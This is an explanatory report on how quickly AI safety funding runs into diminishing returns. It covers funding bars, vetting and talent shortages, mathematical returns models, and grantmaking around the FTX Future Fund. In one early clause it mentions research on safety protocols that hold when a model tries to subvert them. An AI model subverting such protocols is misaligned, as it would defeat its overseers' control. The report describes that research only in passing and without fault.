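# How Quickly Funding Exhausts Good Opportunities in AI Safety, Under Short and Long AI Timelines

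## What it means for funding to run out of good opportunities

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Companies have fairly weak commercial reasons to pay for this work, so a good deal of it relies on philanthropy. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, sort Coefficient Giving's AI grants into three groups. "Visibility" covers testing what AI systems can do and forecasting what comes next. "Safeguards" covers technical methods for keeping systems under control, information security and policy research. "Capacity" covers fellowships, courses, conferences and career advice for people entering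 the field. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives examples including a Stanford benchmark of hacking skill, research at the nonprofit Redwood Research on safety protocols that hold even when a model tries to subvert them, and MATS, a programme that connects early-career researchers with mentors. Most of the money for this work goes to salaries, stipends and computing time.

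Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the other sources of money. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give. Funds such as Astralis pool money from many donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks part-time evaluators to recommend grants, which are funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, also by Moskovitz. On Manifund's own platform, individual "regrantors" use their own judgement to give away budgets. Companies and governments also have programmes, including the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, and a pooled alignment fund at the UK's AI Security Institute. Coefficient gives far more than most of these funders. It gave roughly seven-tenths of the 2025 money in the bulletin's table, though some grants appear there twice.

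### Five projects and a budget

Suppose a funder has five proposals that cost $1 million each, and has scored how much good each would do: 10 points for A, 8 for B, 5 for C, 3 for D and 1 for E. With $2 million, it funds A and B and gets 18 points, an average of 9 per million. That average doesn't help someone decide whether to give more, because A and B are already funded. Another $1 million would go to C and add 5 points. This 5 points per million is the **marginal return**, the good done by the next dollar.

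If the budget doubles to $4 million, the funder adds C and D, and the total rises by 44% to 26 points. The marginal return drops from 5 to 1, since only E remains. **Diminishing returns** means that the marginal return falls as total spending rises. The **returns curve**, a graph of total points against total spending, keeps rising but gets flatter.

When people say that a field has run out of good opportunities, they usually mean that the next project falls below the **funding bar**, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. A project below the bar, such as E, would still do some good. If this funder sets its bar at 4 points per million, it pays for A, B and C and leaves the fourth million unspent. The field's **absorptive capacity**, the money it can use in a period before the next project falls below the bar, is then $3 million. If the funder lowers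 its bar to 2, absorptive capacity rises to $4 million, although no project has changed. A claim that AI safety "can absorb" some sum therefore means little unless the speaker names a bar.

Where the bar sits depends on what else the money could do, now or later. Open Philanthropy (2016) called this the "last dollar" question, meaning that a grant today should do more good than whatever the funder will buy with the last of its capital. The charity evaluator GiveWell uses a more mechanical version for global health. It scores programmes as multiples of a benchmark based on giving cash to poor people. It may lower the bar when it expects more money and raise it when it expects less (GiveWell, 2026). In 2026 GiveWell lowered the bar from 8 times the benchmark to 6. Coefficient, which uses different units, halved its global health bar the same year, from about 2,000 to about 1,000, according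 to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

### When the list itself grows

So far the list of projects has been fixed. Suppose instead that two new proposals, F (worth 9 points) and G (worth 8), arrive before the budget doubles, and that each also costs $1 million.

| Budget | List | Projects the funder picks | Total points | Average per $1m | Value of the next $1m |
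|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | A–E | A, B | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| $4m | A–E | A, B, C, D | 26 | 6.5 | 1 |
| $2m | A–G | A, F | 19 | 9.5 | 8 |
| $4m | A–G | A, F, B, G | 35 | 8.75 | 5 |

Spending is twice as high in the last row as in the first, but the next million is worth 5 points in both. The field does have diminishing returns, since on either list the marginal return falls when the budget goes from $2 million to $4 million, but those two rows alone don't show it. The extra budget moved the funder along the returns curve, while the arrival of F and G shifted the curve, so that the same budget could achieve more. Most real figures combine the two movements, and many disagreements about AI safety funding come from mistaking one for the other.

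Global health has the clearest published case of the mixture. GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the lower bar accounts for only around $90 million of the 2026 grants. If the total reaches $1 billion, other causes account for nearly $500 million of the growth. GiveWell points to a research team that grew from 38 people to 79 in two years, a deliberate search for bigger projects, and gaps opened by foreign aid cuts. These causes aren't fully separate from the increase in funding, because expecting more money can lead a funder to find more good opportunities. GiveWell probably wouldn't have hired so many researchers if it hadn't expected to have more to give away.

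Coefficient had a similar experience for a while. Good Ventures' available assets rose by roughly half between the end of 2023 and late 2025, yet the global health bar fell only from about 2,100 to about 2,000. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) credits this partly to strong opportunities its staff had found in new areas such as lead exposure. Seven months later, Coefficient raised the $175 million to $1 billion and halved the bar. This was a much larger step along the curve than the ones its search for new areas had been offsetting.

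Curves also differ in steepness, which mathematical models usually reduce to a single exponent, the elasticity of returns. Coefficient Giving judges GiveWell's curve to be flatter than its own, partly because direct delivery of health programmes scales more readily than advocacy or scientific research. On a flat curve, lowering the bar slightly allows much more spending. AI safety is largely research and policy work, so the analogy suggests a steep curve at any given moment, but it provides little evidence about how fast the list of opportunities grows.

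The list has grown enormously in AI safety. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put at least a 10% chance on transformative AI within 20 years and considered the risks an outstanding cause, but reported that it had not seen many opportunities to give. It was already trying to create them by building up people and organisations. The direct form of this is now called active grantmaking, in which a funder identifies a gap and recruits someone to fill it instead of waiting for applications. In the example, the funder goes out and finds F.

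### Shortages of money, people and judgement

Project C can go undone even when it clears the bar, and what an extra donation achieves depends on why.

In a **funding-constrained** field, C has a capable team and the funder knows it is good but has no money left. A new million starts the project quickly and buys about 5 points. In a **talent-constrained** field, C is a good idea that nobody capable is free to run. The million stays in reserve, raises the pay of people already at work, or goes to a weaker project. In a **vetting-constrained** field, C has a team and money is available, but nobody with enough time and knowledge has checked whether C is really a C or an E. A donation to the overloaded funder has to wait, while the same donation from somebody who knows the team well might earn the full 5 points.

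The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Talent vs funding constraints* compares two imaginary organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable to hire. The other has under $1 million, just covers its costs, and has had to turn away several able applicants. An extra $500,000 would pay for new staff at the second organisation but change little at the first. The difference shrinks over a longer period, since money can also train researchers or hire people to assess grants, but it takes time for this to produce more opportunities worth funding.

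The idea of a vetting shortage goes back at least to a 2019 essay, *EA is vetting-constrained*, about effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its anonymous author knew founders who couldn't get grants despite the billions nominally available, and thought that either the projects fell short of grantmakers' high standards, or grantmakers lacked the staff to find out whether they met them. Grantmakers disputed the second explanation in the comments. One fund manager had received fewer applications than expected, had time to spare, and was reasonably confident that about half fell below the bar. Another grantmaker, from Open Philanthropy, thought the essay was half right. In their view, funders had already made some of the easy grants, and each further one took more work to check, advise or reshape, which amounts to diminishing returns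 on staff time.

By 2026 Coefficient itself was making the vetting argument. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to reconcile with the facts. The commenter named five established organisations that could put an extra $10 million to good use, and asked what there was to investigate if they were good and short of money.

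Muehlhauser replied that an organisation Coefficient rates highly can still have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want more of its income to come from other donors. It may be waiting in the queue for renewal, or have room to grow that Coefficient hasn't had time to investigate. Or it could spend more in ways that do some good, but "not above our ROI bar on the current margin". Only the last reason is diminishing returns. The first concerns the source of the money, and the delays are a vetting problem. A funding gap is therefore weak evidence about whether the marginal return is high or low.

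Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that it could typically offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, partly because some groups fall outside Good Ventures' scope and others want only a minority of their income from it. If that estimate is right, the field has no single marginal return, because the return depends heavily on the donor. Coefficient was also using the estimate to recruit donors, so it should be treated with some caution.

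Funders have difficulty telling vetting shortages from talent shortages. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports both, saying that staff time is the grantmaker's main constraint and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If vetting were the only shortage, there should be many excellent unfunded proposals. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants when the organisation was called Open Philanthropy, said that a lack of grantmakers had held those grants back too much, but also that when the team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised at how few excellent, ready-to-fund projects it found.

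### Why the size of the funder matters

A small donor can treat the marginal return as roughly fixed. Someone who adds $10,000 to the original $2 million funds a small part of C at 5 points per million. A funder who adds another $2 million at the same apparent rate expects 10 points but gets 8, because the first million uses up C and the second has to go to D. Coefficient is in the larger funder's position across much of AI safety, so it has to consider how fast returns fall as well as what they are today. It has to estimate that speed separately for each timeline scenario (an assumption about when transformative AI, which changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive), because the scenario determines the scores. A scheme that pays for doctorates might be project A if transformative AI is fifteen years away and project E if it is three. A donor with $10,000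 who believes in the three-year scenario can give it all to the best project for that scenario, but a funder that supplies most of the field's money and acts on the same belief would use up the best projects and move on to worse ones.

### What good evidence would look like

The ideal evidence would compare how much safer the world became when the same field received $100 million and when it received $200 million. Nobody can run that comparison for AI safety, because the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, and the technology changes between one year's grants and the next. A funder could in principle run a smaller test by randomly choosing some proposals that fell just short of its bar, funding them, and following them for several years alongside the ones that just cleared it.

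The field mostly has substitutes: grantmakers' impressions of their own margin, scores that evaluators assign before a project starts, counts of researchers and mentors, and the prices of labour and computing. Scores are unreliable even where the underlying data are better. In 2025, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving both assessed a sample of Coefficient's global health grants, and their estimates differed by a factor of roughly 3, according to Coefficient. Many of Coefficient's grants in that area fund policy and research, as in AI safety. Coefficient halved its bar in 2026, a smaller change than the gap between the two organisations' estimates.

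Success stories are another common substitute. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) argues that because a few grants account for most of the good, a few successes can prove the value of its programme. Its example is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023 and later merged with Resolution, the alignment organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million. This measures success partly by another funder's decision to give money, which isn't the same as making the world safer. Even a real success is evidence only about the average grant or the best one. A programme with twice the budget would have funded Timaeus too, and the extra money would have gone to the next grants on its list.

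## Mathematical models of diminishing returns to safety spending

A funder that expects to make hundreds of grants over many years can't rank them all by hand, because most of the proposals don't exist yet. Modellers therefore use a smooth formula for how much good a given amount of money does. They usually pick one of three shapes for the formula, and that choice determines much of the result before they enter any numbers.

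### Three shapes for the returns curve

The simplest returns curve is a power law. If a funder spends x, the good done is k·x^η, where k sets the height of the curve and η is the elasticity of returns, meaning that a 1% rise in spending increases the good done by about η percent. The marginal return is kη·x^(η−1), so returns diminish whenever η is below 1. Doubling the budget multiplies the total good done by 2^η and the marginal return by 2^(η−1), whatever the initial budget.

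A power law suits a field with a few excellent projects and many weaker ones. Suppose a funder ranks its options and finds that the 10th is worth a quarter as much as the 1st, the 100th a quarter as much as the 10th, and so on. The total value then roughly follows a power law with η at about 0.4. If the value instead drops by a factor of ten each time, the total grows logarithmically.

On a logarithmic curve, spending x does k·ln(x) of good, and the marginal return is k/x. Every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good and halves the marginal return. Marginal returns fall slightly faster than under any power law with η above zero.

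An S-shaped curve starts flat, steepens, and flattens again. The usual formula is the logistic function, 1/(1+e^(−l(S−S₀))), where S is the work done, S₀ is the midpoint and l sets the steepness. The marginal return rises up to the midpoint and falls after it. This shape makes sense when a result needs some minimum amount of work. In early 2020, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would almost certainly not have been enough to develop a Covid-19 vaccine and get doses to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have been.

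### Why research might have logarithmic returns

The main argument for the logarithmic curve comes from a series of essays by Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The argument starts with a single problem whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. A certain amount of work would solve it, and any less would achieve nothing. If the required amount is equally likely to lie in each order of magnitude between a and b, the chance of success once spending reaches z is ln(z/a)/ln(b/a).

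Suppose the bounds are $1 million and $1 billion. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does raising it from $500 million to $1 billion, which costs 500 times as much. The curve is smooth because the funder doesn't know how much money the problem requires, although the problem is solved only once spending reaches that amount. A funder who knows more should use a different curve. For example, if part of the task is routine work with a known cost, the chance of success stays at zero until spending covers that part.

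Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a field of many unrelated problems. Suppose their difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each batch that is ten times harder costs about ten times as much as the last and does about the same amount of good, so total benefit again grows with the logarithm of spending. The result roughly holds if researchers choose problems perfectly, by benefit per unit of cost, or if they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once.

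The logarithmic approximation is less accurate as a field nears completion. In one of the essay's examples, 100 equally valuable problems each take 5% more work than the one before, and researchers work on all of them in parallel. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, the marginal return falls by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would mean a factor of 2. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9.

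Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cites drug approvals, experience curves in industry and past research progress as evidence for logarithmic returns. *Most problems don't differ dramatically in tractability (under certain assumptions)* adds mathematics, where the percentage of conjectures resolved each year stayed roughly constant while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially. None of this evidence comes from AI safety, which may not meet the argument's conditions. The argument excludes cases where one discovery is far more valuable than the next, yet some AI safety funders defend their programmes by saying a few grants produce most of the benefit. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the approximation can fail at the beginning of a field.

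Another difficulty is whether x stands for annual or cumulative spending. In Cotton-Barratt's formula for cost-effectiveness, an extra unit of research is worth kB/z, where B is the benefit of a solution, k measures tractability and z is everything invested so far. If a field has received $1 billion so far and plans to spend $200 million this year, doubling this year's budget raises the total from $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion, so the marginal return falls by only about 14%. If the logarithm applied to the annual budget instead, the marginal return would fall by half.

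Whether a model should base diminishing returns on the running total of spending or on the annual budget depends on which resource is limited. The running total is the better measure if easy problems are running out, since each can be solved only once. If the limit is researchers' and grantmakers' time, which renews every year, the annual budget is better. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses the running total to compare safety work aimed at AI that arrives early with work aimed at AI that arrives late.

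### Giving now or later

Michael Dickens applied similar reasoning to the question of when to spend. In Dickens's model, a funder decides once a decade how much of its capital to put into safety research and invests the rest. The funder doesn't know when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human ability in all areas) will arrive, or how much research would make it safe. If AGI arrives before the funder has paid for enough research, everyone dies. Otherwise, humanity survives and the funder can spend its remaining capital on other good things.

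If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by about 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at 3% of capital a year. If the median arrival date is ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% after that. If the median is 100 years away, it is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Diminishing returns in this model come from uncertainty about the threshold. Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so the funder loses nothing by rushing. The model therefore omits the shortages of people and vetting that grantmakers complain about. When a commenter asked about labour, Dickens tried an example in which the field has 1% of the workforce it needs and can grow it by 20% a year. With a 2050 median, the best plan in that example was to only build capacity until 2050.

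### Cook and Corlouer's model, step by step

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model, with around 40 adjustable inputs. One funder controls all the money and decides how much to spend each year on research (x) and on influence over AI developers (y). The model tracks three stocks, starting with money, M, which earns a return r:

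growth in money = r·M − x − y

The stock of research, R, covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models:

growth in research = x^η · R^α − λ·R

Here η sets how fast returns diminish within a year, and λ is the rate at which old research stops being useful, put at 3% a year. The exponent α describes how existing research changes the price of further research, which shifts the returns curve as the field grows. When α is above zero, research is parallel. Each advance opens new questions that more people can work on, so the next unit gets cheaper. When α is below zero, research is serial, and progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve.

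Influence follows the same kind of equation, with its own exponents and an extra factor for competition, because a dollar buys less influence as more companies and governments get involved. They guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much as in 2015.

The model combines research and influence into a single number, preparedness, and one parameter sets how well each can substitute for the other. If they are poor substitutes, the scarcer one limits preparedness. The logistic function converts preparedness at a given moment into the probability that AGI goes well if it arrives then. For each possible arrival date, the model multiplies this probability by the chance that AGI arrives on that date and applies a 2% annual discount. It then adds up the results across all dates, and a computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest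 total.

### Where the exponents come from

Cook, who supplied the inputs, set the exponent η at 0.3 for research (90% range 0.1 to 0.6), which means that the best fifth of research spending produces about 60% of the results. For influence, Cook guessed 0.2 (range 0.1 to 0.5), lower because costs vary so widely, from about $100,000 a year for a community builder to about $100 million for a stake in an AI company. Cook suggested estimating the research exponent from citations or from votes on a research forum but didn't do it, and reported spending at least five minutes on each input, "sometimes no more". Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse the numbers.

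The table works out what different exponents imply.

| Returns curve | Doubling annual spending multiplies growth by | Marginal return falls by | Halving the bar multiplies absorptive capacity by |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.6 | 1.52 | 24% | 5.7 |
| η = 0.5 | 1.41 | 29% | 4.0 |
| η = 0.3 | 1.23 | 38% | 2.7 |
| η = 0.2 | 1.15 | 43% | 2.4 |
| η = 0.1 | 1.07 | 46% | 2.2 |
| Logarithmic | (adds a fixed amount) | 50% | 2.0 |

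At the central guess for research, a funder needs about ten times the money to double the rate of progress. With an exponent of 0.6, it needs about three times the money, and with 0.1, about a thousand times. Checks of recent spending that rely on these exponents should use the whole range.

The exponent also understates the effect of a lasting budget increase if research is parallel. Under the growth equation, a budget held at x for long enough builds a stock proportional to x^(η/(1−α)). Cook's default for research is α = 0, which leaves the exponent at 0.3. With α at 0.5 it becomes 0.6, so permanently doubling the budget eventually raises the stock by 52%, although growth in the first year rises by only 23%. With α at −0.5 the long-run exponent drops to 0.2. For influence, Cook chose α = 0.3, which gives a long-run exponent of 0.29, close to the default of 0.3 for research.

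### No single elasticity for the whole model

Cook and Corlouer also varied the funder's starting money around their estimate of $4 billion and found the best schedule for each amount. The success scores below (the discounted probability that AGI goes well) are theirs, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Starting money | Success score | Elasticity since the row above | Percentage points per extra $100m since the row above |
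|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | 0.031 | | |
| $40m | 0.044 | 0.15 | 3.6 |
| $400m | 0.092 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| $2bn | 0.219 | 0.54 | 0.8 |
| $4bn | 0.317 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| $6bn | 0.386 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| $40bn | 0.668 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Ten times the money makes the score 2.1 times as high, close to what a constant exponent of 0.3 would give. But a tenth of the money cuts the score to 0.29 of its former value, while the same exponent would give 0.5. The elasticity rises from 0.15 to 0.54 as the budget grows, then falls to 0.29. A very poor funder is on the flat left end of the S-curve, where most of the score comes from work already done, and a very rich one is near the top, where the curve flattens again.

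Even so, the average return per extra dollar falls at every step. The S-curve on its own would give a funder with little money increasing returns, but each extra dollar buys so little additional research and influence that the gain disappears. These elasticities apply to a budget spent over decades, so they aren't alternative estimates of the annual η.

Cook and Corlouer based the $4 billion on $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community, assuming that roughly 15% would go to AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried held $17 billion of that wealth, and his crypto exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published. Applying 15% to the remaining $15.3 billion gives $2.3 billion, close to the amount in the row where the success score is 31% lower.

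### How fast they recommend spending

The next table gives the average share of capital that Cook and Corlouer would spend each year over 2022–2030. The figures in brackets show the improvement in the success score over spending a steady 4% a year.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
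| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% (+2%) |

The rates are approximate, and their text gives different figures in different places for the two later hard cases, ranging from 5% to 9%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time, so every rate in the table implies spending more. But the gains vary, and in the hard 2030 case the best plan does only 12% better than the 4% plan despite spending almost nine times as fast.

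The advice also became more moderate when Cook stopped treating the guesses as exact. In November 2022, Cook drew nearly all the inputs at random from their ranges and looked for the spending rates that did best across all the draws. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and about 6% after. This version let the funder make a last burst of spending after learning that AGI was close, which probably lowered the rates somewhat. The advice to spend faster than 3% is therefore much better supported than the 35% figure.

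### Objections to the model

The model keeps the exponent η constant as the field grows. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge this, and say funders seem to be short of vetting capacity and of promising projects that can scale. They expect returns to diminish more slowly as grantmakers seed new projects, and suggest letting η vary over time or making returns depend on the previous year's spending. The second change would matter a lot for a field whose budget jumps, because doubling in one year probably achieves less than doubling over five. In the published model, only η reduces the returns to a sudden increase in spending.

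They consider the model's treatment of outside research its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. The model accounts for safety research by universities and other groups only through crude adjustments. If outsiders do a lot of this research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also treats safety research as separate from AI progress, so better AI tools don't make the research cheaper unless the user adds that effect.

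When the model came out, a reviewer liked the general approach but thought it had mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One mistake was that changing the units of money could reverse the effect of a lower exponent. For spending of $200 million, a lower exponent gives less research, as it should, when money is measured in millions (200^0.3 is 4.9 and 200^0.6 is 24), but more when it is measured in billions (0.2^0.3 is 0.62 and 0.2^0.6 is 0.38). This distorts any comparison between periods with different exponents, such as before and after a warning that AGI is near. Cook replied that the main results avoid this error because they leave out spending after a warning and measure money in millions.

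The same reviewer questioned the assumption of a single funder. If several funders react to one another, the problem becomes a game in which each funder's best spending rate depends on what the others do. Cook thought a single funder was a fair approximation because the main donors share a goal.

Another commenter thought that spending so much faster would clearly be a bad idea, and wondered which assumption was wrong. Lavish spending might damage the community's reputation, or worthwhile projects might run out. A power law excludes both possibilities because it assumes that each additional dollar always does some good.

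### Models from 2025 and 2026

Economists have since asked how much a whole society should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that spending cannot remove part of the risk and reduces the rest exponentially, by a fixed proportion with each extra unit of money. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the reducible risk, but Jones tries values from 0 to 99% because nobody knows the real figure. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most cases, and the average across random draws is above 8%.

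Jones's curve has almost no diminishing returns at the scale of philanthropy. US output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so an extra $1 billion lowers the marginal return by about two thousandths of one percent in Jones's baseline. In Cook and Corlouer's model, doubling a $1 billion research budget lowers the marginal return by 38%. Jones's curve may be reasonable for a national programme that has years to build laboratories and train people, but a grantmaker can't use it to estimate how quickly next year's applications will get worse as more of them are funded.

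*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is even less informative on this point. It finds that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if that risk were only about 1%. The calculation compares risky AI with AI that is certain to be safe, so it estimates what eliminating the risk is worth, but not how much an extra dollar of safety spending would reduce it.

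Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the allocation of computing power instead of money. An AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger, so earlier work reduces danger for longer. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking computing power from customers and using more of it early for safety lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these as results of assumed risks, not as forecasts.

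The model does contain an exponent, 1/2, so halving the computing power for capability research slows that research to 71% of its former pace. But the exponent is also an assumption. It describes capability research inside a company that can reassign its chips without finding new researchers or vetting their proposals, so it isn't a better number for grantmakers than Cook's 0.3.

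## Grantmakers' reports before and after the collapse of FTX, 2021–2023

Between February 2022 and July 2023, AI safety gained a very large new donor, lost it within nine months, and went from a reported shortage of projects to a reported shortage of money. Formulas for diminishing returns are meant to predict how the marginal return changes when a budget jumps or falls, so this period is a chance to compare their predictions with what grantmakers saw.

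### More money than projects

In 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had more money for AI safety than it could find uses for. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky discussed the problem that year in *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Open Philanthropy funds. He and the host were discussing longtermist giving, which aims to improve the long-run future and at Open Philanthropy mostly meant work on AI and pandemics. Karnofsky agreed with the host that the imbalance between money and projects seemed to have grown over five years, although the host had once expected new money to attract enough projects to correct it. There weren't enough people who could run great projects, or enough people who could identify them.

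Another reason Karnofsky gave, unrelated to staff, was that longtermists didn't have a long list of things they were confident should change. He compared them to a young company that shouldn't raise a lot of money and hire a lot of people yet because it doesn't know what it is trying to do. He was sure that Open Philanthropy could find "money pits" if it wanted to, such as climate change, systems for detecting and treating new diseases, or AI research that needs a lot of computing power. But he preferred to fund research on basic questions and building the field, and to keep the rest of the money invested. He said a money pit discovered in 30 years would still be useful, "assuming that's not too late for everything".

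The August 2021 essay *How to turn money into AI safety?* tried to explain why available money wasn't being spent. Its only source for the surplus was word heard "through the grapevine." It argued that the main difficulty was turning talented people into researchers whom funders would pay, rather than a shortage of talented people.

Few university programmes suited AI safety well, so the author proposed two-to-five-year training places at research organisations, part internship and part graduate school. Each person would leave with work of their own to show funders. Such schemes take up researchers' time, so funders would have to pay for them specifically.

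Trained people then needed somewhere to work, but there were only a few AI safety organisations, and each took on only a few people. Each newcomer needed supervision from someone who already knew the work. New organisations needed founders with a reputation, who mostly came from existing organisations. If, for example, a researcher needs three years of experience before supervising one newcomer, the field can at most double every three years, whatever its budget. The author concluded that funders who wanted a large field later had to start growing it immediately.

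Funders also relied on credentials to choose among applicants because they had no time to investigate strangers. The author imagined much stronger vetting, with a long conversation every day for a week instead of a one-hour interview. For small grants, though, it might be cheaper to lower the standard and accept more failures, as long as quick checks could still catch frauds.

One commenter doubted that the field could scale up this way at all, because researchers hadn't agreed on what the problems were. Nobody could write the textbook without knowing what belonged in it, and organisations couldn't hand parts of the problem to new staff because they hadn't worked out how to divide it. But another commenter argued that if nobody knows which approach will work, many people should try different ones, and that they can do so without a standard course or a particular supervisor.

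A participant in the discussion accepted this for small budgets, and probably for budgets somewhat larger than what the field was spending, but thought that with a lot more money, researchers would start to work on whatever looked good to funders. Someone else thought that a shortage of money would make this worse, because applicants learn from every rejection to imitate what grantmakers like. The exchange was partly about whether extra money would eventually make the field worse, which none of the participants had data on.

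### A steep curve or a high bar?

Low spending doesn't by itself show that good opportunities run out quickly, because a funder with a high bar also stops early.

Open Philanthropy's funding bar was supposed to depend on its "last dollar", the least valuable thing it would ever buy. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, released in January 2021, Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described an attempt to estimate the value of that last dollar. In global poverty, cash transfers provide a floor, because they can absorb billions of dollars while the marginal return barely falls. Cotra looked for a similar floor in longtermist giving.

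She chose research to speed up the response to new diseases, including broad-spectrum vaccines, rapid testing and stockpiles. She ruled out AI safety because the field was so small that a funder might not find anything to spend the money on. The calculation assumes that humanity will eventually be able to stop new diseases quickly, and that a huge programme could bring this forward by several months or a year. If the ability arrives in 2040 instead of 2041, the programme removes part of one year's risk that a pandemic destroys humanity's future.

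The cost came to about $200 trillion per "world saved", or $20 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk. Cotra intended the figure to be conservative and thought at the time that AI work was more cost-effective. The figure also assumes roughly constant returns, so it can serve as a minimum standard for AI grants but doesn't show how quickly additional grants become less cost-effective. Cotra was starting another estimate for AI, in which ten interventions would each receive a tenth of the money.

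Cotra said Open Philanthropy was finding substantially fewer longtermist grants than it wanted because the fields were small. If it had been willing to fund everything above the $200 trillion floor, this shortage would be good evidence that returns diminish steeply. But Karnofsky's money pits included much the same kind of disease research, and he had decided to leave them for later. So Open Philanthropy's bar was higher in practice than the floor, and its spending was low partly because it chose to wait.

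Cotra expected the most opportunities in AI safety to appear roughly five to ten years before transformative AI, when the problem would be clearer and more people would want to work on it. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2055, so the best years for spending would be around 2045 to 2050. A funder who expected transformative AI in 2030 would have had much less reason to save, even if the same projects were available.

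### What "too few projects" can mean

A funder who reports too few projects may mean that nobody has thought of enough good ones. Karnofsky's remark about the missing list and the reply about a field without agreed problems were both complaints of this kind. In that case, returns to funding diminish quickly, because more money achieves little until someone works out what else to fund.

In other cases the ideas exist, but too few people have proved that they can carry them out. Most of the August 2021 essay is about this problem. Or funders may lack the staff to recognise good projects, in which case the returns to funding diminish more slowly than funders think.

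Karnofsky seems to have believed all of these, but they lead to different predictions about what a rich new funder with its own grantmakers would find. Such a funder appeared a few months later.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund (2022) launched in late February 2022, with money mainly from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give up to $1 billion. AI was one of about ten areas of interest. The fund especially wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively.

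Its most unusual method was regranting, which Manifund's platform also uses. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) offered independent part-time grantmakers budgets, typically from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. Staff would check their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and preferred new projects to organisations that effective altruist donors already supported. The fund started with 21 regrantors and soon had more than 100. It also held an open call for applications, and its staff made some grants directly.

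In June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) published its results so far. Rounding explains why some of the columns don't quite add up.

| Route | Grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31m | 60 | $11m |
| Open call | 69 | $27m | 15 | $5m |
| Staff | 25 | $73m | 1 | $5m |
| All | 262 | $132m | 76 | $20m |

AI received 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. Some of the $34 million for effective altruism probably also helped AI safety by bringing people into the field.

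The regranting results support the view that funders had lacked people to judge projects. Staff thought they would otherwise have missed most of these grants, and that the projects were about as good as those they funded in other ways. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. But more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while a few had used up their budgets and received more. The staff were also assessing their own programme within four months of its launch, and they said it was too early to judge several of its aims, including the launch of new projects.

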